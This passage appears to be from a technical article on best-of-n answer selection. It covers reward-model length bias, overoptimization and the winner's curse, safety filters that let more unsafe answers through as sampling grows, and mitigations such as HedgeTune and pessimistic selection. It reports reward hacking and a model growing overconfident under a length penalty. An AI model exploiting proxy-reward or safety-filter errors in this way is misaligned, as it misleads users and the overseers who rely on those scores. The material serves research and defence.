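The old DeBERTa model was no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths. It reached 83.7% when the correct solution was rewritten to be verbose, because it favoured longer text. The four newer models did worse with verbose solutions, and AllenAI's lost 25 points. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. Some of the drop could also be justified if the rewriting introduced mistakes into the correct solutions.

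The correction changes the reward model's internal state without retraining it. Just before the model computes a score, its state is a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues average the states for verbose correct solutions and for concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. The result, p, is a direction that represents verbosity. They then remove the part of h that lies along it:

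h′ = h − (p·h)p

For example, if p pointed along the first number in the list, the correction would set that number to zero and leave the others unchanged. The model then computes its score from h′ as usual.

For DeBERTa, the correction removed nearly all of the apparent skill on verbose solutions, as it should. For AllenAI's model, it closed about three-quarters of the gap between concise and verbose solutions. On RewardBench 2, the five models' average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

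### How selection amplifies a small bias

Suppose a selector's score is

score = quality + c × length

where quality and length are independent and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With c = 0.5, the score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.5²), or 1.12. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.12 = 1.97. Quality contributes 1/(1 + c²) of that on average, which is 80%, or 1.58. The remaining 0.39 is c × length, so the winner is 0.79 standard deviations longer than a typical candidate. If answers average 400 words with a standard deviation of 100, the winners average 479.

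| Candidates | Winner's extra length | Winner's quality | Quality with a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 1.05 | 2.10 | 2.34 |

The selector gets 89% of the possible gain in quality at every n, but the answers it picks get longer as n grows. With a weaker bias of c = 0.1 and 16 candidates, it gets 99.5% of the gain, and its picks are still 0.18 standard deviations longer than typical. A weak bias can lengthen the answers users see while hardly affecting their quality.

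In this model, the winner's extra length, in standard deviations, equals the correlation between score and length multiplied by the expected maximum of n draws. Fein and colleagues had their five reward models each choose among 64 solutions to each of 807 school mathematics problems. Within a problem, DeBERTa's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with length, so its winners should be about 0.7 standard deviations longer than average. For the newer models the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.03, so their winners should be about average in length.

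The correction raised the share of problems solved from 32.8% to 36.4% with DeBERTa and changed it by at most 0.2 points with the other four models. The average over all five rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The newer models' tendency to score verbose rewrites lower had little effect here, probably because solutions from one generator rarely differ in length by a factor of nearly three.

An LLM judge compared answers to general instructions chosen with and without the correction. After an adjustment for length, the judge preferred the corrected choice 51–54% of the time for four of the models, but only 46% of the time for AllenAI's, even though the correction had brought that model's correlation with length closer to zero.

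### Controlling for length

Benchmarks that compare chatbots often adjust for answer length. One version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares chatbot answers, estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes AdapAlpaca, which instead compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. These methods help rank models, but best-of-n needs a length correction that works among answers to the same prompt.

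One way to correct for length is to estimate how scores rise with it and subtract the difference. Huang and colleagues' 2025 method does this by fitting one curve to answers from many prompts. In Fein and colleagues' tests on general instructions, it cut the average overall correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection is affected by the correlation within prompts. The average size of that correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and it was negative for four of the five models. With AllenAI's model, the method also lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 71.5% to 67.9%.

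A single curve may fail because the effect of length varies between prompts. Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers that one model had written to three creative prompts. GPT-4 nearly always preferred the longer answer when the lengths differed enough, but the pattern for small differences varied between prompts. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) replaces the usual straight line with a flexible curve and reports better best-of-n results. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) extends the correction to formatting features such as paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

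### Correcting too much

If longer answers are better on average, subtracting the whole effect of length also removes the part that reflects quality. Suppose quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, and the selector adds a bias of 0.5 × length as before. Its scores then rise by 1.0 for each standard deviation of length, and half of that rise reflects higher quality. The table shows the results with 16 candidates.

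| Selector | Winner's quality | Winner's extra length |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| Biased, uncorrected | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| Biased, whole effect of length removed | 1.53 | 0 |

In this example, the correction does more harm than the bias because it also removes the half of the length effect that reflects better answers. Subtracting only the undeserved half would give perfect selection, but dividing the effect requires evidence of quality beyond the scores and lengths. Even the perfect selector picks answers much longer than typical, so long winners don't prove bias.

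Balancing the training data can also make a reward model undervalue answers that are long because they are complete. Developers balance the data by choosing preference pairs so that the longer answer wins about as often as the shorter one, which stops the model from learning length as a shortcut. Fein and colleagues cite Bu and colleagues, who observed in 2025 that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and produce poor results.

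Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model with a penalty for length. Its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but it expressed more confidence and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels. This experiment involved training rather than selection, but a selector with the same penalty might also favour confident answers, since hedging takes words. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running a corrected reward model in best-of-n and measuring the confidence and flattery of the winners as well as their length. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced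 it with another.

### Telling the judge what counts

You can try to correct an LLM judge's length bias through its prompt. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tells the judge not to reward length, headings or the number of examples for their own sake. Extra material counts only if it is correct, relevant and not repetitive, and a short answer that meets the criterion is not marked down. This is the right standard, but a judge may not follow it. When Xu and colleagues told judges to ignore the order of the descriptions in a marking scheme, their order bias hardly changed.

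A separate criterion for conciseness gives the judge something specific to check, but many marking schemes lack one. In the collections that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses, 90.2% of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. After training on such criteria, a model met 42.5% of them, up from 27.6%, while the share it met of criteria about avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became longer and included more incorrect claims, although the criteria may not have been the cause.

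A conciseness criterion should therefore test whether the answer avoids repetition and irrelevant material. The judge must read the whole answer before marking this criterion as met, as the instructions in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) require. Guan and Du's conciseness judge selected shorter solutions with little loss of accuracy, but these were solutions to mathematics problems, where a checkable final answer limits how much a short solution can leave out. For open-ended questions, the judge also needs a completeness criterion, because an answer that stops halfway can also be free of repetition.

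## Why can sampling more answers make the chosen one worse?

Adding candidates to a set can raise the highest score but never lower it. The quality of the top-scoring answer usually rises too, but it can level off or fall, because a larger set is more likely to include an answer that the selector badly overrates. When the score (the proxy reward) rises while the quality (the true reward) falls, the result is reward hacking, even though the generator hasn't changed.

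### The winner's curse

When bidders in an auction have to estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder tends to have overestimated it and so to overpay, which is known as the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to best-of-n. A candidate's score is its quality plus an error, so it can come top because it is good, because the error is in its favour, or both. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even if the selector's errors average zero over all candidates.

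The earlier calculation for a selector that rewards quality plus length also works for random errors. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then on average half of the winning score is quality and half is error. With 16 candidates, the winning score averages 2.50 and the winner's quality 1.25. With 256 candidates, the averages are 4.00 and 2.00. The average overestimate grows from 1.25 to 2.00, but the chosen answer also gets better.

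Overestimation alone therefore does not lower quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions with a mean of zero:

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

The fraction is the same for every score, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Sampling more answers can make the chosen one worse only if there is a different kind of error.

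### A rare answer that scores highest

Suppose one sample in 1,000 is worthless but scores higher than any ordinary answer, perhaps because its format triggers an error in the reward model. The selector then picks a worthless answer whenever the candidates include one. With n candidates, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 1.6% for 16 candidates and 64% for 1,024. The table assumes that ordinary answers have an average quality of 50 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, that the selector ranks them perfectly, and that a worthless answer has a quality of 0.

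| Candidates | Chance of a worthless winner (%) | Winner's quality otherwise | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 50 | 50 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 68 | 67 |
| 64 | 6.2 | 73 | 69 |
| 256 | 22.6 | 78 | 61 |
| 1,024 | 64.1 | 82 | 30 |

Quality peaks at around 50 candidates, and with 1,024 the chosen answer is much worse on average than a single random sample. Yet in a test on random pairs, this selector would pick the better answer 99.8% of the time, because only 0.2% of pairs contain a worthless answer.

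Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why such tests miss the problem. With 16 candidates, the winner has a 15% chance of being in the top 1% of the generator's answers, as ranked by score. The chance rises to 47% with 64 candidates and 92% with 256. A benchmark that averages over all answers therefore reveals little about the part of the ranking that matters most when there are many candidates.

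To make this exact, let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u of the score, with u running from 0 to 1. The average quality of the answer that best-of-n returns is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

The factor n × u^(n−1) is the probability density of the winner's percentile, which shifts toward the top as n grows. If answers with higher scores are always at least as good on average, Q never falls as u rises, so V never falls as n grows. More samples can hurt only if Q falls somewhere. Because the formula uses percentiles, stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order doesn't change V.

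### Which errors turn the curve down

Whether Q starts to fall depends on how often the selector makes very large errors. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0, and the selector scores each answer as its quality plus an independent error. An answer that scores 10 is then either a good one with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. The table shows the percentage chance that an answer with a given score is good, for three error distributions.

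| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 73 | 75 |
| 5 | 99 | 73 | 68 |
| 10 | >99.9 | 73 | 60 |
| 100 | >99.9 | 73 | 51 |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than one of 9, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good answer. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error 2.7 times less likely, however large it already is, so the evidence stops getting stronger as the score rises. Student's t has heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are relatively common. An error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so an extreme score is hardly any evidence of quality.

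Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results for best-of-n when true quality has an upper and a lower limit. As n grows, quality keeps rising towards the maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually falls back to the quality of a random answer with heavy-tailed errors. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality declined with the heaviest-tailed errors at all six levels of correlation between score and quality that they tested. A higher correlation weakened the decline and changed where it began.

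The chosen answer can be worse on average than a random one if the selector makes larger errors on bad answers than on good ones. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. An answer that scores 5 is then bad more than 98% of the time. In one such simulation, the quality of best-of-n answers declined as n grew, even though the selector's ranking accuracy was 83%.

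### Gao and colleagues' experiment

To compare different amounts of selection, researchers measure how far the chosen answers have moved from the generator's usual output. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero for a single random sample and grows as the chosen answers become less typical. For best-of-n, it is usually calculated as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from the density of the winner's percentile. The average logarithm of that density is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u for the winner is −1/n. KL grows slowly, from 1.8 for 16 candidates to 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

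Having people rate enough answers to measure the effect of selection at this scale would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues instead let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the candidates, a proxy chose among them, and the gold model scored the choice. With d = √KL, the average gain in gold score over a random answer followed the formula

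R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the gain's initial growth rate, and β determines how quickly further selection cancels the gain. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means a KL of 4 and about 148 candidates. The gain is 1.0 at the peak, 0.95 with 1,000 candidates, 0.66 with 60,000, and zero with about 24 million. On a curve like this, going somewhat past the peak lowers quality only slightly, though it wastes a lot of computation. The decline is far more gradual than in the example where a worthless answer always wins.

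Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

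Independent normal errors never lower the true reward, so something else must cause the decline. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that extreme selection finds answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They did not test this explanation directly. The experiment also leaves out the gold model's own mistakes about what people want, so real selection could go wrong in other ways.

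### Can quality turn more than once?

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem about the shape of the curve. As n grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That gives four cases:

- The true reward keeps rising.
- It rises at first and then falls, which is the usual pattern of reward hacking.
- It falls at first and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
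- It falls from the start, so the best choice is a single random sample.

The "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem allows four cases, one of which is steady improvement, so the true reward need not fall despite the theorem's name. When the theorem applies and the true reward has a peak, the best n is easier to find. A developer can increase n until the true reward starts to fall, because no higher peak lies further on.

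However, the theorem needs a stronger condition than the one they give, which is that the true reward is bounded and non-negative. If the true reward goes up and down repeatedly along the ranking, the quality of the chosen answer can rise, fall and rise again as the number of candidates grows. Suppose answers are worthless in the bottom half of the scores, good from there to the 99th percentile, worthless again up to the 99.99th, and good above that. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 49% of the time with one candidate, 92% with five, 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000.

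Gui and colleagues prove a version that allows for this, in which V(n) has no more peaks and troughs than the curve Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V either does the same, only rises, or only falls. Stopping at the first decline is then safe, but a developer can check whether Q has this shape only with labels for true quality at the top of the ranking.

### How common is a decline?

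Cobbe and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is right. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose until there were about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They suggested that the risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly eventually outweighs the benefit of searching further. With 3,200 solutions per problem, a vote among roughly the top 30 gave better results than the top-ranked solution alone.

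Khalaf and colleagues also found that, in some runs with small trained reward models, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. They used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and a gold reward model like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The proxies had 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels deliberately made wrong in some runs. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that turn images and instructions into actions, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high as n grew.

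Declines seem to be rare with stronger reward models and moderate n. Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks, then scored the answers with four reward models. None showed a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer. The only clear decline in these original tests came from a reward model given competition answers without the questions. Its accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256 (95% interval 3 to 9). Gui and colleagues also examined public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks and 65 combinations of task and reward model. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all were in programming.

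These results do not rule out a decline at larger n. An error that affects one answer in 10,000 will rarely appear among 256 candidates, and it has a good chance of deciding the result only when there are thousands of them.

Having a capable judge choose among a few candidates is safer still. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model pick each step of an AI agent's work from four or eight proposed actions. The model picking the actions was stronger than the one proposing them, and accuracy on long computer tasks improved by 5–10%.

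### The effect of more preference data

The height of the peak depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for this, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

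√min(log M, K)

The first limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In the simplified model, the data provides no information about any other answer, so a selector can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. If quality is normally distributed, the best of them is on average no more than √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. The other limit, √(2K) standard deviations, arises because a small set of candidates is unlikely to contain an exceptional answer.

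Once K is well above log M, sampling more candidates cannot raise the maximum possible gain, because the reward model's training data now limits it. The number of candidates worth sampling therefore grows with the amount of preference data. The formula describes how good the result can be but doesn't show how far quality falls if a developer samples too many candidates.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

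The returns from more data diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. The exact formula is less certain than the general pattern. A curve based on log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy, but the tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies. The researchers added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the results do not show whether more comparisons per prompt would help as much.

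### A safety filter followed by a reward model

Some systems first reject candidates that a safety model flags as unsafe, then return the remaining one with the highest reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that drawing more samples can make such a system more likely to return an unsafe answer. This happens when the safety model lets a few unsafe answers through and the reward model mistakenly gives some of them extremely high scores.

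In one simulation, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the other 60%. Among the candidates that pass, safe ones have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe candidates and 1.0 for the unsafe ones. With one candidate, 2.3% of the returned answers were unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Picking at random from the candidates that passed kept the unsafe share near its starting level, so the reward model's ranking caused the increase.

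The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and sampled 256 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, filtered the responses, and a separate classifier judged which of the remaining ones were actually unsafe. The table shows the percentage of returned answers that were unsafe with each of two reward models, Beaver and a Skywork model. The last two columns split the figure for 256 candidates by cause, and may not add up to it exactly because of rounding.

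| Reward model | 1 candidate | 256 candidates | Only unsafe answers passed | An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Skywork | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |

The responses, filter and safety labels were the same for both reward models, so the difference comes entirely from how the models ranked the responses. More samples made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. A developer who tests only the filter would miss this. The safety labels came from a classifier that makes mistakes, so the percentages are approximate.

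### Judges that accept wrong answers

A judge that gives pass/fail verdicts can fail in a similar way when right answers are rare. Suppose 1% of a generator's proofs are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right proofs and 15% of the wrong ones. In Mahdavi and colleagues' test, GPT-5 passed 7 of 48 flawed proofs, or about 15%. Out of 10,000 proofs, the judge accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 1,485 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 6% of the accepted proofs are right.

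The same judge would be useful on easier problems. If 10% of the proofs were right, 41% of those it accepted would be right, and that share would rise to 86% if half the proofs were right. If only 1% were right, the judge would have to accept fewer than one in 100 of the wrong proofs for most of the accepted proofs to be right.

Sampling more proofs makes the judge more likely to accept one, but it doesn't raise the 6%, because the judge is as likely to wrongly accept each new proof as the last. Each proof has a 15.8% chance of passing, so the system usually returns nothing when it samples one proof, but returns a proof 94% of the time when it samples 16. The extra samples mostly lead the system to return a wrong proof where it would have returned nothing. People can also write text to sway a judge, which would make false acceptances more common.

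In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that generate programs until one passes a set of tests. If the tests miss some bugs, more attempts cannot raise a system's accuracy above the accuracy of the programs that pass. To measure this limit, they selected programs using the original tests from two programming benchmarks, then used much larger sets of tests to check which programs were correct. One faulty program was supposed to return only the positive numbers from a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

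Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Several could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, but accuracy has a ceiling for any generator whose selector sometimes accepts wrong answers.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that a larger share of the returned programs were wrong when more attempts were allowed. Each attempt is independent of the previous ones, but easy problems are usually solved within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

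Suppose half the problems are easy, and each attempt at one has an 80% chance of producing a right program and a 1% chance of producing a wrong program that passes. For the hard half, the chances are 1% and 5%. The table shows the percentage of all problems for which the system returns a right or a wrong program. The last column subtracts the wrong percentage from the right one, which assumes that a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good.

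| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 43.1 |
| 10 | 53.2 | 19.8 | 33.4 |
| 100 | 57.7 | 42.2 | 15.5 |

The number of right programs keeps rising, so a benchmark that counts only those would favour 100 attempts, but two attempts are best for a user who also bears the consequences of wrong programs. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm from a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested. When the harm was high enough, not using the model at all was better. When wrong programs did less harm, the best limit varied a lot between models and was much higher for some, such as the Code Llama family.

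## How can selection be protected from a flawed scorer?

The simplest protection is to stop sampling before extra candidates do harm. To find that point, a developer generates a large pool of candidates for each of a set of held-out questions, and labels their true quality with an answer key or human raters. One pool is enough to test every n. Suppose you rank its N candidates from the lowest score to the highest and draw n of them at random. Candidate i has the highest score in the draw only if the other n − 1 all rank below it, which has probability

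C(i − 1, n − 1) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting each candidate's true quality by this probability gives the average quality of best-of-n. With a pool of 100 and n = 10, the ten highest-scoring candidates win 67% of the draws, so accurate labels matter most at the top.

Suppose a candidate's true quality equals its score's percentile, from 0 to 1, except that the highest-scoring 1% of candidates have quality 0. Picking the highest-scoring of n candidates then gives an average quality of n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1). That is 0.49 for one candidate, 0.81 for 9 or 10, 0.59 for 50 and 0.36 for 100, so a developer who measured quality on held-out questions would set n to about 10. This choice assumes that users' questions resemble the held-out ones. It also applies one n to all questions, although quality may start to fall sooner on some than on others.

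### Selecting less aggressively

Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). For scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 and λ = 5, the chances are about 62%, 37% and 1%. With λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.

This helps when a candidate is slightly overrated, but not when its score is extreme. A fourth candidate with a score of 3.0 would win more than 99.9% of the time. Replacing each score with its percentile among the generator's answers limits the damage, because no percentile exceeds 1. In the example with the worthless top 1%, soft best-of-n with λ = 5 then gives an average quality of about 0.76, no matter how many thousands of candidates there are. The best λ, between 10 and 11, gives about 0.81, which is no better than ordinary best-of-n with the best n.

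Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, makes n random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more candidate than that number (11 on average when μ = 10), and returns the one with the highest score. The results are very close to those of the exponential weighting that soft best-of-n approaches with a huge pool, which gives the highest average score for a given KL. At the same average score, the KL of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 higher. The method has only one setting, μ, and needs no large pool, but true quality falls if μ is too high, just as it does when n is too high.

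HedgeTune finds the setting for any of these three methods. It needs a set of answers with both a proxy score and a true score, and works in three steps:

1. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles, u.
2. Write the average true quality of the chosen answer as a function of the setting (n, λ or μ).
3. Find the setting where the slope of that function is zero.

For best-of-n, with r(u) as the true quality at percentile u, the condition is

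∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

In the example, the solution is n = 9.5, between the two best whole numbers. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that score and true quality have zero covariance among the chosen answers, so favouring high scores more strongly no longer helps.

HedgeTune relies on true quality having a single peak, because a slope of zero can also mark a low point. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem does not fully guarantee a single peak. They suggest getting the true scores from an LLM judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Any mistakes in those scores then affect the setting HedgeTune chooses.

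In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the proxy's ranking at the top. When the reversal affected 5% of the answers, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates. With trained reward models, tuning each of the three methods avoided the decline in true reward. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which selects an answer at random.

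### Combining scores with agreement

Best-of-n is partly a matter of luck, because a new set of candidates can produce a different winner. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, examined 500 mathematics problems and found about 175 on which best-of-64 was right between 10% and 90% of the time. If the right answer is the most frequent winner on such a problem, it can be found more reliably by estimating what would win most often. Their method does this without generating more candidates:

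1. Generate and score N candidates.
2. Draw m of them at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw, and record the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat this many times, for instance 10,000, and return the answer recorded most often.

Each draw must be smaller than the pool. If the draw size m equals the pool size N, the top-scoring candidate appears in about 63% of the draws and wins all of those, so the method just returns the best-of-N answer. Setting m to the square root of N works well.

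Suppose you rank 16 solutions to the circle problem by score. The top solution ends in 8, the next three end in 56, the next six all have different answers, and the last six end in 8. Best-of-n returns 8, and so does a plain vote, by seven to three. With m = 4, a solution ending in 56 scores highest in 46% of the draws and one ending in 8 does in 25%, so Majority of the Bests returns 56.

Only the order of the scores matters, so a candidate scored far too high gains no more than one that barely comes first. But if a wrong answer wins most often, the method returns it almost every time.

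The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 128 candidates from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward model is ArmoRM. MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 61.4 | 63.0 | 66.5 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.7 | 50.3 | 57.7 | 57.4 |
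| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 91.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.8 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 77.4 |

Majority of the Bests beat best-of-n in 23 of 30 combinations of test, generator and reward model, tied in two, and lost in five by less than a point each. Weighted voting did about as well in most rows of the table, but it depends on the scale of the scores. With a different reward model, weighted voting solved only 36–55% of the CommonsenseQA problems, while Majority of the Bests solved 77–81%, probably because this reward model's scores have no meaningful zero.

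*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement as a filter. It groups candidates by final answer, drops any answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold α, and returns the remaining answer with the highest average score. The idea is that a reward model is least reliable on answers the generator rarely gives, because it has probably seen few like them in training. In the circle problem, a threshold of 15% leaves only 8 and 56, and 56 wins unless the top solution scores high enough to lift the average of the seven solutions ending in 8 above 56's average. A threshold of 20% would remove 56, which has three of the sixteen samples.

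Di and colleagues guarantee that, given an accurate enough scorer, more samples will not make their method, Best-of-Majority, worse. The guarantee assumes that there is a single best answer, and it sets the threshold α to three-quarters of the probability that the generator gives that answer. Developers don't know this probability, so they have to tune α. With 500 candidates per problem on MATH-500, Best-of-Majority solved 86.0–87.4% of the problems, depending on α, while majority voting solved 86.4% and best-of-n 83.6%. The best α beat majority voting by only five of the 500 problems. On AIME 2024, Best-of-Majority's accuracy held steady up to 2,000 candidates, while best-of-n tended to get worse.

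Neither method works unchanged on open-ended text, because no two essays are identical. Majority of the Bests would return the highest-scoring essay. Best-of-Majority would do the same or, with a higher threshold, reject every essay. A developer could first group texts by meaning, but similar essays can still differ in quality.

### Distrusting unusual answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose pessimistic selection, which limits how much a larger n exposes the selector to scoring errors. Each candidate gets a weight of

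max(0, (score − t)/β)

where β controls the caution, and the method sets t so that the weights average 1. It then picks a candidate at random in proportion to the weights. For scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, β = 0.2 gives t = 0.65 and chances of 58%, 42% and 0%. With β = 1, the chances are 43%, 40% and 17%.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.2, the limit is 6, so a worthless answer that makes up one sample in 1,000 is selected at most about 0.6% of the time, however many candidates there are. In the earlier example with 1,024 candidates, ordinary best-of-n returned such an answer 64% of the time.

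Huang and colleagues also compare how far each method can fall short of an ideal selector. Let ε be the scorer's typical error on random answers, and let K be a number that is larger when good answers are rarer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

best-of-n: K/n + ε√n

pessimistic selection, with the best β: ε√K

Only the first formula contains n, and its second term grows without limit as n increases. No method that uses only samples and scores can guarantee much better than ε√K. But finding the best β, like finding the best n, requires questions for which the true quality of the answers is known.

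In tests with Phi-3-Mini as the generator, pessimistic selection had a higher average than best-of-n in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. With the smallest reward model, choosing the top-scoring answer of 8,192 lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6%, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimistic selection by 12.4%. Huang and colleagues tuned β but not n, which gave pessimistic selection an advantage. Their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly as good as pessimistic selection when answers are simply right or wrong.

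Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this method is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike. They instead lower each candidate's score according to how unfamiliar it looks to the reward model. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal state. When the network predicts badly for a new candidate, the candidate is probably unlike those answers, so the size of the error becomes a penalty:

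adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error

This adds roughly as much computation as scoring each candidate once more. The table shows percentage accuracy with 512 candidates from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Yu and colleagues trained the network only on answers to school mathematics problems.

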